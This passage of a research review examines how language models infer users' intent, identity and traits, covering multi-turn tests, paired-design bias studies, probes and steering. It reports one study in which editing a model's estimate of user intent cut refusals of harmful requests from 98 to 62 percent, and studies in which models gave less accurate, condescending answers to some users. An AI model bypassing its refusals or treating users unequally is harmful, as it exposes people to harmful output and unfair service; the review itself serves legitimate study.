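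In their account, a model often treats the user's next piece of information as a sign that its previous assumption was right. If the model has just said three hours and the user adds another detail without objecting, it keeps using that figure. Clark and Brennan consider this standard of acceptance too low.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to have another model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant sees it. The rewriting model follows guidelines drawn from earlier failures, for example that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it. The researchers report that this recovered much of the lost performance in several models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. If the same assistant succeeds with the rewritten instruction, it already had the skill to do the task. But the rewriting also replaces a long conversation with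 a single instruction, so its success doesn't show whether the assistant had misread the user's intent or failed to recall earlier messages.

Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models can't close the gap, because the information needed to identify the intent is missing and every model falls back on what an average user would want. That information is missing after Jay's first message, when no model could know about the melting. By the last message, though, the user has supplied everything, and the models do well when given the same information in a list. Liu and colleagues also point out that weak and strong models lost a similar share of their scores. They put the loss at about 60 percent, but in Laban and Hayashi's results that is roughly the share the models kept. A similar loss across 15 models from one period doesn't show that better training couldn't reduce it.

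Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the test with factual questions. They tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and older ones such as GPT-4o-mini. They split 750 questions, each requiring the model to combine several facts, into clues that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Splitting the questions lowered the models' average score by 17 percent when they answered from memory, and by 11.7 percent when the system also searched a collection of documents using everything the user had said so far.

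These losses are well below 39 percent, but that doesn't mean newer models have largely overcome the problem. The answers were short facts, which leave less room for assumptions to accumulate than programs do, and Handa and Azad credited each conversation with its best answer. The averages also mix old and new models. The retest does show that the loss extends beyond the tasks Laban and Hayashi chose and persists when a model can look things up.

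### Choices hidden in working code

All of these tests score the final answer against a target, but a program can reach its target and still contain choices that the user never made. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, set out to list these choices. Wu counts an unstated choice as an implicit assumption only if another choice would also have satisfied the prompt but changed the code's behavior.

One of Wu's examples is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o wrote a function that returns the numbers' positions in the list, although the request didn't specify this. Suppose a developer runs it on the prices 5, 2, 11 and 7 with a target of 9. The correct pair is 2 and 7, but the function returns 1 and 3, because programmers usually count positions from zero. If the developer's shop page displays these as prices, customers will see two items priced at 1 and 3 that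 supposedly cost 9 together. The program has found the correct pair, and it doesn't crash or give a warning.

The model may have chosen positions because the request resembles a common job-interview exercise that asks for them. The same seven lines also assume that only one pair will fit, that the function should return an empty list if none does, and that it is worth using extra memory to run faster. A developer who wanted positions and had no duplicate pairs would never need to know about these assumptions.

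Wu collected 180 programming tasks with ambiguous or incomplete prompts and found 676 implicit assumptions in the resulting code. Each task had between two and five, with an average of 3.8. They fall into six categories:

| Category | Example of what the model decides | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Whether the code accepts an empty list | 86% |
| Error policy | What the code does when it fails | 81% |
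| Performance | Whether to use more memory to save time | 76% |
| Data format | Whether to return positions or values | 75% |
| Persistence | Whether to save data permanently | 4% |
| Security | How to protect stored passwords | 3% |

Persistence and security are rare partly because 150 of the tasks came from two standard sets of programming exercises, in which neither appeared. They can still matter a great deal. In another of Wu's examples, a request for a login system produces code that protects passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The login works normally, so the developer wouldn't notice the problem by using it.

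Wu then tested whether language models could find the assumptions in finished code. The models were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of known assumptions that a model finds with the share of its proposals that are correct. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 when a proposal only had to fall in the right category, and 0.66 when it also had to describe the same decision. A model may therefore detect that the code contains a choice about errors without identifying which one.

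GPT-4o scored higher, but it had written the reference list, so its result partly measures agreement with itself. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 candidate assumptions for 30 tasks and agreed that 110 were valid. Nobody checked the other 150 tasks in the same way.

The average of 3.8 counts opportunities for misreading. It doesn't measure how many misreadings occurred, because the tasks had no real user whose wishes the code could contradict. Many of the choices would suit most developers, and the count depends on how finely GPT-4o divided the decisions. Still, the model could have asked about each assumption. Wu cites HumanEvalComm, a benchmark of programming requests with ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete requirements, on which models usually wrote code instead of asking.

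### Where the "true intent" comes from

In these tests the experimenter defines the user's intent and can get it wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives direct evidence of this. Its researchers built 504 conversations, similar to Laban and Hayashi's, in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. Each conversation came with a list of the pieces a model needs before it can answer. A fixed rule labelled the request as underspecified until the user had revealed all of them.

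Eight people checked the conversations and repeatedly found that the lists of necessary pieces included some that only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. Suppose a user asks for a list of names in alphabetical order and later adds that A should come before Z. Under the faulty labels, a model that sorted the names straight away would be marked as answering too early, even though it had understood the request. The researchers removed such pieces and dropped 81 conversations with other faults.

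A different weakness of the planning puzzles is that Sikes and Sreedharan deleted goals at random, whereas what real people leave unsaid is usually related to what they say. A customer who wants the rent paid almost certainly doesn't want overdraft fees, and a model could infer that without seeing a plan. A model that can't guess a randomly deleted goal about block 2 may still be good at guessing what bank customers want.

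Simulated users are also easier to deal with in some ways and harder in others. Laban and Hayashi expect larger losses in real conversations than in theirs, because their simulated user always supplies enough information in the end and never goes off topic. But a real user who was told that Jay needs three hours might reply, "No, they're melting!", while the simulated user just gives the next piece of the problem. Liu and colleagues give this passivity as a reason the models' errors build up. Because the simulated user has no way to object, these tests also can't show whether a person would have noticed the misreading.

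## Experiments that change only who seems to be asking

Suppose Emily and Michael each ask a chatbot for help with a budget, in the same words, and get different plans. Because the requests are identical, the difference must come from the names or from chance. If it persists when an experimenter sends both versions many times, chance is an unlikely explanation. In this *paired design*, the experimenter holds the request constant, varies one cue to the user's identity, and attributes any consistent difference in the replies to that cue. The cue may be a name, a dialect, a writing style or a trait the user states. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses a typical version, in which each task comes with eight combinations of age, gender and nationality.

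The experimenter sees both replies and so can detect an influence that a user would miss. But a difference between the replies doesn't show that the model estimated anything about the user, or that its estimate was wrong.

### Stereotyped interests

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether a model assumes a user's identity from the user's interests. They built 14,000 conversations from templates in which a user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mentioned only neutral items, such as bread, while others mentioned items stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men. The user stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status at the start of some conversations but not others.

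The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small and open. To read the models' estimates of the user, the researchers inserted an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and applied a probe to the activations. They had trained the probe only on the users' introductions, not on the foods and hobbies. They also measured *surprisal*, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to a particular next word. The group with the lowest surprisal is therefore the one to which the model gives the highest probability.

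When the user stated no race but mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4 percent when the items were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. But when the user asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers. Indirect requests sometimes revealed the assumption. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop.

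The unfinished sentence prompts the model to name a race, so these readings don't show that it estimates one while recommending soup. Gemma's probe also became more erratic as neutral conversations went on, so its exact percentages are less reliable.

Neplenbroek and colleagues could identify definite errors when the user stated one identity and then mentioned interests associated with another, such as a man who asks about clothing design. Stating an identity generally weakened the effect of the stereotypes but didn't remove it. According to the probe, Llama assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. For white and non-binary users, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one.

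Some of these errors appeared in the replies. Gemma mentioned the stereotyped gender in an additional 7.8 to 26.3 percent of its answers to indirect questions, depending on the genders involved. Those questions called for the user's gender, so the error would probably appear less often in ordinary requests.

### Earlier tests of judgments, accuracy and refusals

Tests on older models found that cues to identity could affect more serious matters. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared African American English with standard American English. It adapted the *matched guise* technique from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Models judged the writer of a tweet that began, for example, "I be so happy when I wake up" in African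 American English or "I am so happy when I wake up" in standard American English.

In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction 68.7 percent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the researchers told the models that the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English. These figures combine translated pairs with unrelated tweets in each dialect. The unrelated tweets may also differ in topic, but the two sets gave broadly consistent results.

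GPT-4 favored adjectives such as "intelligent" and "brilliant" when asked openly about African Americans, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when describing writers of African American English. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 suggested that training on human feedback had improved the open descriptions without clearly changing the hidden associations. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects or nonstandard writing could explain the results, and concluded that it could not do so adequately. However, the models were describing a third person, so the experiment doesn't show how they would answer a user who wrote in the dialect.

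Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put the cue in the user's own message. They placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the accuracy of the answers. In one experiment, the biographies differed in education but kept the same hobbies and very similar language. The scores on science questions were:

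| User's biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| American, more education | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| American, less education | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Iranian, more education | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Iranian, less education | 69.3% | 95.4% |

Claude lost about a quarter of its accuracy with the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Across the wider set of experiments, Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography.

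Some of Claude's replies suggest that it misunderstood the purpose of the biography. When asked about inflation, it said it was speaking in "simple, broken English" and described life in "my village". It seems to have treated the biography as a character to play. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count such replies as condescending or mocking, and a real user might well take them that way. But playing a villager is a different mistake from assuming that the user can't understand the answer. Claude also made the second mistake when it told one user that a question's terminology seemed beyond their experience in their small village.

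Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) found in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* that refusals can also depend on a user's apparent politics. They gave GPT-3.5 a user's short self-introduction followed by a request that it sometimes refused. When asked for a conservative position, the model refused self-described conservatives 44 percent of the time and liberals 76 percent. When asked for a liberal position, it refused conservatives 68 percent of the time and liberals 40 percent.

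Li and colleagues then checked whether the model treated other users as if they had stated a political view. For each introduction, they listed the refusal rate on every request and calculated

score = correlation with the refusals conservatives got − correlation with the refusals liberals got.

A higher score means that the model's pattern of refusals was closer to its pattern with conservative users. Fans of American football teams with more conservative supporters tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.42). This is better evidence that the model inferred users' politics than a difference in refusal rates alone would be, because it shows that the kinds of requests the model refused varied with the politics of each team's supporters.

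The introductions were a weak point because they differed in more than the trait under study. GPT-3.5 wrote them itself, five for each identity. Women's introductions mentioned gender, while men's did not. Two sets written for the same ethnic group could produce different refusal rates on requests for restricted information, such as how to cheat on a test, though not on political requests.

### The cue or the inference

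A cue can change a reply without the model drawing any conclusion about who the user is. If a message with a smiling emoji gets lighter book suggestions, the model may have inferred that the sender is a woman, or it may have learned that cheerful messages tend to precede cheerful replies. The paired design can't separate these explanations with only one cue.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several ways of signalling that a user belongs to the same group. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, asking for medical, legal or salary advice in cases where the user's race and gender should make no difference. They signalled race through a first name, African American English, earlier conversations with real people of that race, or a plain statement in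 the chatbot's memory.

If the model's reply depended on an estimate of the user's race, different cues for the same race should have had similar effects. The researchers calculated how far each cue shifted the answer to each question from the answer without a cue, and then correlated the shifts. The correlation was only about 0.66 between different cues for the same race, but about 0.98 between Black and white users when the type of cue was the same. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the race it was meant to signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues gave opposite results for which race got the more favorable advice.

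The researchers also asked the models to guess the user's race. This table gives the share of prompts with cues for a Black user in which the models guessed correctly:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | About 0% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

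OLMo never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than those of the other models, by 4 to 8 percent on average. This is the strongest evidence in the study that wording can alter advice without an inference about race. But the model may have inferred something else about the user, such as education or mood. The models' guesses may also differ from whatever estimate shapes their advice.

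A model's guess about the user still seems to matter in some cases. When GPT-5.2 guessed that a user was Black, it recommended a salary $1,239 higher than when it guessed that the user was white, after the researchers accounted for the question, the race the cue was meant to signal and the complexity of the wording. The guess made almost no difference to its medical and legal advice. The salary result is a correlation, so something else in the prompt could have affected both the guess and the recommendation.

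In realistic conversations, the topic may influence a model's advice more than any guess about the user's identity. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), topic, sentiment and other features of the language predict differences in high-stakes advice far better than inferred demographics do. The models also had trouble inferring demographics from realistic conversations, though this had looked easy in earlier studies with invented ones. But because people from different groups tend to raise different topics, a model that responds only to the topic can still give those groups different advice.

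### Inferring a trait without acting on it

A model can also estimate a user's trait and leave its advice almost unchanged. In August 2026, an experimenter tested this with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 in a small, informal set of trials.

Two invented users chatted with the models over several turns without stating their social class. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question. After the models answered, the experimenter asked what income they thought each user had. Gemini estimated roughly $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and $85,000 for the second, about a tenfold difference. Its salary advice was $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second, about 2 percent apart. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure but pointed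 to Aspen and boarding school as clues.

Names had a similarly limited effect. The models gave fictional characters called José incomes of about $42,000 and those called Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for each. In 40 replies about chest symptoms, the models told every user to take the symptoms seriously, whatever the name.

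Requests about taste produced clearer differences. Someone who used emojis and exclamation marks when asking for a book was more likely to get romances, while someone who asked bluntly was more likely to get science fiction and thrillers. Travel suggestions emphasized safety and wellness more for users who seemed feminine, and adventure, surfing and nightlife more for users who seemed masculine.

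The experimenter suspects that post-training teaches models to ignore social assumptions where using them would look like discrimination, and to use them where it would pass for personalization. The results fit this idea but don't test it, because nobody compared the models before and after post-training. Since the income question came last, Gemini may have formed its estimate only when asked. The experimenter also asked the model afterwards about the sender of the emojis, and it described the sender as probably a woman. That answer can't establish what caused the book suggestions, because the model could have responded to the playful style and guessed the sender's gender later.

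One way to separate the two would be to have the sender of the emojis state that he is a man. If the romances continued, gender would be a less likely explanation, although Neplenbroek and colleagues' results show that a model can keep applying a stereotype after such a statement. The model might also have inferred from the style that the sender wanted something light, which is an inference about intent and possibly correct.

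Smaller models can have a similar gap between what they represent and what they use. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the entire stated identity in a prompt hardly changed a model's predictions of people's opinions. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the change amounted to 3.9 percent of its total error. Predicting opinions is different from advising a user, but the result shows that even an explicitly stated identity may have little effect on a model's output.

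### When the reply should depend on the user

Some differences between paired replies are desirable. A woman and a man who ask which cancer screenings they need should get different lists, but they should get the same help when they ask for a fix to the same spreadsheet formula.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, divide requests into three groups on this basis. A request is *invariant* if the answer should stay the same when the user's demographic details change, *dependent* if a correct answer needs those details, and *agnostic* if either treatment is acceptable. For an invariant request, they require

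p(h | x) ≈ p(h | x′),

where x and x′ are versions of the prompt that differ only in those details, and h is the substance and tone of the reply. The wording may vary as long as the advice, assumptions and tone remain similar. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can dispute which group a request belongs to.

Book suggestions are a disputed case because one reader may welcome suggestions that suit people like her, while another may resent them. Neplenbroek and colleagues take the stricter view that a model should remember an identity the user has stated but not infer one from stereotypes. Even a model that correctly guesses from emojis that a user is a woman may suggest the wrong books if she wants a thriller.

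Ordinary post-training can increase unwanted differences between replies to different users. Demir and colleagues took requests that should get the same answer whoever asks, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on pairs that differed only in the user's race or gender. The training used a *reward model*, a separate model that scores replies. The replies became more helpful overall, but in ratings by other language models they also varied more with the user's race or gender, in substance, tone and assumptions about ability.

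The method compares replies only with other replies to the same prompt. If the reward model scores a warm tone higher for one group and a plain list higher for another, training reinforces each style separately, and nothing penalizes the difference between them. Demir and colleagues swapped the demographic words in the replies and scored both sets under the same prompt, which slowed the growth of the differences but did not stop it.

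This result seems to conflict with the suggestion that post-training keeps social assumptions out of salary advice. Both could be true if the developers of GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude trained specifically against discrimination in such cases, but the August tests provide no evidence of how these models were trained.

The format of a test also affects what it can detect. Tonneau and colleagues restricted replies to yes, no or a number, which made millions of comparisons practical but meant the test could not detect differences in tone or explanation. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with one method did well on such restricted tests but inserted irrelevant phrases about the user's race or gender in longer replies.

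## Decoding the user's traits from a model's activations

A researcher can't tell from replies alone whether a chatbot took the sender of the emojis for a woman, but one with access to the model's activations can look for the estimate itself. Much of the research on this builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, in which Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) looked for representations of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot model from Meta. They then altered these representations to see whether the replies changed.

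### Invented users and two kinds of probe

To train a probe, researchers need many conversations with users whose traits they know. Real data of this kind is scarce, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play the users. They instructed the models to show the assigned trait in the user's messages. For example, an "older adult" user might mention retirement or grandchildren.

They trained two linear probes for each trait. The *reading probe* uses the activations that follow an added prompt asking the model about the user. The *control probe* uses the activations at the end of the user's own message, before the reply begins. The added prompt may help the reading probe by making the trait relevant where the activations are taken, but it may also lead the model to estimate a trait it would not otherwise have estimated. The reading probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate and the control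 probes 91 to 96 percent.

Chen and colleagues also steered the model, using the control probes' weights as directions. On questions whose answers could reasonably depend on the trait, most replies changed in the expected way. The researchers built a dashboard that shows people the probes' readings of them, and tried it with users.

*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to several open models and reported that the user model had a causal effect in all of them. On 120 requests, steering had the same effects as stating the user's trait in the prompt. When the researchers gradually raised a model's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status, the items it suggested became steadily more expensive. They also deleted individual words from the user's message and measured how much the probe's reading changed, which identifies the words the reading depends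 on.

In both studies, the probes assign each user a value from a fixed list. For age, the 2025 study used child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Gender originally had a non-binary category, but the researchers dropped it because the invented conversations and the resulting probes confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. The probes therefore classify every user as male or female.

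### What the wording gives away

*How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by the independent researcher Pranjal Garg, compares Chen and colleagues' probes with classifiers given only the wording.

Garg reads each probe score against the floor, here the score from wording alone, and a *ceiling*, the best score that any predictor could reach from the full input. The difference between floor and ceiling is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

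U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If U is 0, the probe does no better than a prediction from the wording alone, and if U is negative, it does worse. If U is 1, the probe recovers everything available from the input.

To find the floor for Chen and colleagues' probes, Garg trained classifiers on the same invented conversations, using only single words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters. No language model was involved. The results, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the floor, were:

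| Trait | Floor (wording only) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four reading probes fall within the floor's confidence interval, and all four control probes score below the floor.

Garg could not estimate the ceiling for these conversations and set it to 1, the highest possible accuracy. For gender, that leaves a headroom of 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. The reading probe scores 0.02 above the floor, so

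U = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

Garg's table gives 0.27, probably because the calculation used an unrounded floor. Neither figure is very informative, because the headroom is so small. If the true floor were 0.89, at the bottom of its interval, U would be 0.45, and with a floor of 0.94 it would be zero. Garg therefore relies on comparing the scores directly.

The cues come from what the role-played users wrote. A classifier given only the users' messages did about as well as one given the whole conversation, with accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98. Some of the cues reflected the model playing the user more than the trait. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The published data had no Llama conversations for education.

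Garg concludes that "the published accuracies cannot establish a user model", but does not conclude that the model lacks one. If a classifier that only counts words can easily predict the user's age from a conversation, the model probably can too. We would therefore expect high accuracy whether the model has estimated the user's age or only preserved the words that reveal it.

Telling these apart requires data in which the wording doesn't reveal the trait. Garg's reanalysis of another study, on whether models represent the truth of a statement, gives a clearer result. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were 97 percent accurate on Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier trained on the same comparisons was 49 percent accurate, about chance. The probes must therefore have used something other than wording. Kwon's birdhouse probe passed a similar test for intent, but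 no comparable result exists for the four traits that Chen and colleagues studied.

The closest test in these studies uses Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender but had not been asked to display it in their writing. Probes trained only on the invented conversations scored between 0.70 and 0.85 in the 2024 study, and Chen and colleagues report 89.5 percent in the 2025 one. These scores may be well above what a classifier using only the wording would reach, given how much accuracy Garg's gender classifier lost when it moved from one model's conversations to another's. But people of different genders may also write about different subjects on Reddit, which could help a wording classifier too. To settle the question, someone would need to train a wording classifier on the invented conversations and test it on the same comments.

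### How much steering adds

Garg's method measures how much evidence a probe score provides. It does not test whether the model uses the information, but steering does.

But steering doesn't establish what the direction represents. In the invented conversations, age correlates with subject and style, so a probe could separate older adults from children by detecting talk of pensions, grandchildren or homework. Adding that direction might bring pensions into an answer about saving money even if the model had no estimate of the user's age. A judge comparing the replies would still count this as a success, because the answer would suit an older person better.

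Any large enough change to a model's activations can also disturb its replies, so it helps to compare the probe's direction with a random one. Chen and colleagues (2024) did not report this comparison. Holmov and colleagues later found that random directions changed 13 percent of one small model's answers about the user and 27 percent of another's. Random changes probably don't explain Chen and colleagues' results, because they should not consistently shift replies toward the intended age or gender. But a comparison would have shown how much of the effect was specific to the probe's direction.

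The 2025 comparison with stated traits is stronger evidence. Steering had the same effects as statements such as "I'm seventy", which give the model information about the user. This result is easier to explain if the direction represents the user's age than if it represents only pensions, though a stated age may also activate the model's representation of pensions.

The 2025 study presents its evidence as *causal mediation analysis*, which tests whether one thing affects another through an intermediate step. Here the first step runs from the user's traits to the activations, and the second from the activations to the reply. Steering supports the second step, but the first rests on the probes' accuracy, the evidence Garg questions. A more direct test of the whole chain would keep the user's cues in the conversation, hold the model's supposed estimate of the user constant, and check whether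 the usual difference in the replies disappears.

Steering therefore answers part of Garg's objection. It makes it unlikely that the probes found only traces of the wording that have no effect on the replies, and it supports the claim that the models contain something that works like a user model. It doesn't show how often that user model affects ordinary replies, because the researchers chose questions where the trait was likely to matter and set the steering strength themselves.

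### Two older limits of probes

Researchers had raised two other problems with probes well before these studies. The first, which Garg credits to a 2019 paper by Hewitt and Liang, is that a probe can learn the task itself. Activations usually preserve much of the original text, so with enough labelled examples a probe can learn that "grandchildren" goes with the label "older adult", even if the model never made that connection. The second is that probes can reach high accuracy even on networks with random, untrained weights, which have learned nothing about people.

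One remedy is to keep the probe simple, so that it has less capacity to compute the trait itself. Chen and colleagues' linear probes are about as simple as probes get, but that offers little protection here because the best wording classifier for every trait was also linear. The invented conversations made the traits so obvious that a weighted count of words was enough to identify them.

The other problem is that a model may not use information that a probe can decode. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gives a recent example from outside user modelling. He showed six open models German texts, including chat messages by students and imitations by other AI systems, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Linear probes separated human from AI texts well, as did classifiers given only the words. The models' own answers did not, and they often gave more weight to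 "AI" for texts by people than for texts by AI. A general preference for answering "human" couldn't cause this, because it would shift all the answers in the same direction.

Training can change whether a model uses what it represents. Laubrock also asked the models whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but the answers of several models that had only gone through pretraining did not reflect it. Post-training largely corrected those answers, but it made answers about authorship worse on average.

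These results are not direct evidence about user traits, because judging a text is a different task from estimating who is asking. However, Kwon's birdhouse test found a similar gap for intent.

### Why a probe trained on the truth can miss a misreading

A more basic problem for finding misreadings is that this kind of probe is trained to predict the user's actual trait, not the model's estimate of it.

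Suppose 100 women write to a chatbot, 20 of them about car repairs, and the model treats those 20 as men. The model's activations may still preserve other features of their writing that are more common among women. A probe trained with the correct labels will learn to use any such feature, because that makes it more accurate. If it labels 18 of the 20 as women, it misses 18 misreadings, and the other two look like ordinary probe errors. A perfect probe would label all 20 correctly and reveal no misreadings.

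Training on invented users may reduce this problem. If the conversations make the trait obvious, the model's estimate probably matches the label, so the probe may learn the direction of that estimate. The probe could then show when the model is wrong about a real person. Chen and colleagues describe cases in which the probe's reading of a person was wrong but matched the model's replies. In those cases the probe seems to have detected a real misreading by the model, but this could be seen only by checking the replies.

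A reading without such a check is hard to interpret. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal attempt to reproduce Chen and colleagues' gender probe on a different model. The probe gave a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. Adding "dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and adding "mum of three" lowered it to 0.50. Both phrases shifted the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by about 2.75, in opposite directions. The neutral message started so far toward male that "mum of three" only brought it to even odds. The model may assume that its users are men unless told otherwise, or the probe may be poorly calibrated for short messages. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the model's replies to the neutral message also treat the user as a man.

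The same ambiguity affects low scores. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested linear probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using two sets of English conversations in which real people had reported their own traits. One set contained about 8,000 conversations with people from 75 countries, and the other about 26,500 with people in India and the United States. The probes usually did better than guessing at random or always choosing the most common group, but their best F1 scores were only around 0.4 when choosing among all the groups and around 0.7 when choosing between two equally common ones. These scores are averages across groups, so a probe can't score well just by recognizing the largest group.

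The gap between these results and the 94 to 98 percent for invented users suggests that ordinary conversations reveal much less about the user. The gap is partly due to the data, since most conversations in the larger set began with a prompt that the researchers had supplied. The low scores could mean either that the models had no clear estimate of these users or that they had a clear one that was often wrong. The second would mean frequent misreadings, but a probe trained on the users' real traits can't distinguish between the two.

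For this purpose, the training labels should be the model's own beliefs about the user. Holmov and colleagues tested probes on three small open models. Probes trained on short messages that opened with a cue to the user's trait and continued with a routine task scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at predicting the models' beliefs about users in natural conversations. Probes trained on those beliefs scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the natural conversations. Some of the difference may come from format, because a short message with a cue at the start looks very different from a real conversation. Even so, a probe that is nearly perfect on planted cues can be poor at predicting what the model assumes about real users.

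A researcher would find misreadings with a probe of the second kind by comparing its readings with what the users report about themselves. In the car-repair example, the probe should now label the 20 women as men, and the researcher would see the error by checking their answers. The result would still depend on how the researcher measured the model's beliefs. Holmov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while Choi and colleagues trained their decoder on revealed beliefs.

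## Changing the internal interpretation and observing the reply

When a user writes in short, plain sentences, the model may give a very simple answer and a probe may classify the user as a beginner, even if the model's estimate of the user's expertise did not affect the answer. To test whether it did, a researcher has to keep the message fixed and change the estimate inside the model.

A researcher can add or remove an estimate that the chatbot has formed of the user. If the chatbot starts explaining what a file is when the researcher strengthens "beginner", the estimate can alter the reply. The ordinary reply depended on that estimate if removing it makes a simple answer more technical. Most of the experiments below add or replace an estimate, so they are better evidence of what an interpretation can do than of how often it affects ordinary replies.

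### Editing the user's apparent intentions

Holmov and colleagues built a tool for such edits from two copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation, and a learned matrix **A** compresses its activations **h** at one layer into 128 numbers, **u** = **Ah**. The second copy reads only a multiple-choice question about the user, but a second learned matrix, **B**, converts **u** into a vector, **Bu**, that is added to its activations. Training adjusts **A** and **B** until the second copy gives each option about the same probability as the model would after reading the conversation. Since **u** is the second copy's only information about the conversation, it has to contain the model's beliefs about the user.

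To edit an estimate, the researchers average **u** separately over users the model classifies as malicious and users it classifies as well-meaning, then add the difference between the two averages through **B** while the model handles a new request. On a set of harmful requests, this cut refusals by Llama 3.1 8B from 98 to 62 percent. Random changes of the same size and edits to the model's estimate of the user's gender had much weaker effects, so the drop can't be just a side effect of disturbing the activations.

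It's less clear which estimate the edit changed. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute changed the model's answers about that attribute 78 percent of the time, and its answers about other attributes 37 percent of the time. The directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a conversational style are nearly the same, with an average cosine of 0.91 (identical directions would give 1). Refusals could depend on any of these estimates, or on a general impression that the user is friendly.

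### Training a decoder on revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, trained a decoder that can answer questions about many attributes, including some it was not trained on. They began with 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, they generated system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) that reveal the value, and user questions whose answers should depend on it. In one pair, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat each day.

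The reply revealed the intended value in 78,964 of the 399,232 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, about a fifth, and in 109,514 of 421,632 for the larger 70B version, about a quarter. The rest were filtered out. Some of the rejected pairs were just poor, but the high rejection rate suggests that a model can be told something about a user and still give a reply that shows no sign of it.

The decoder is a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question about the user. Choi and colleagues replace the activations at the question marks with activations from the original model, and train the decoder to give the answer that fits the revealed belief.

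These activations come only from the user's message, which asks about calories in the same words no matter how often the user exercises. The decoder therefore can't get the answer from the message's wording. The main objection to probes trained on invented conversations was that they might do so. But the activations may still carry traces of the system prompt.

### Agreement with the model and with the facts

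Choi and colleagues then tried the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had answered a questionnaire about themselves. Most follow-up questions were too biased to use here, but two worked for gender in the 8B model: requests for a Wikipedia-style profile of the user and for an obituary. The researchers kept a conversation only if both replies implied the same gender, whether or not it was correct.

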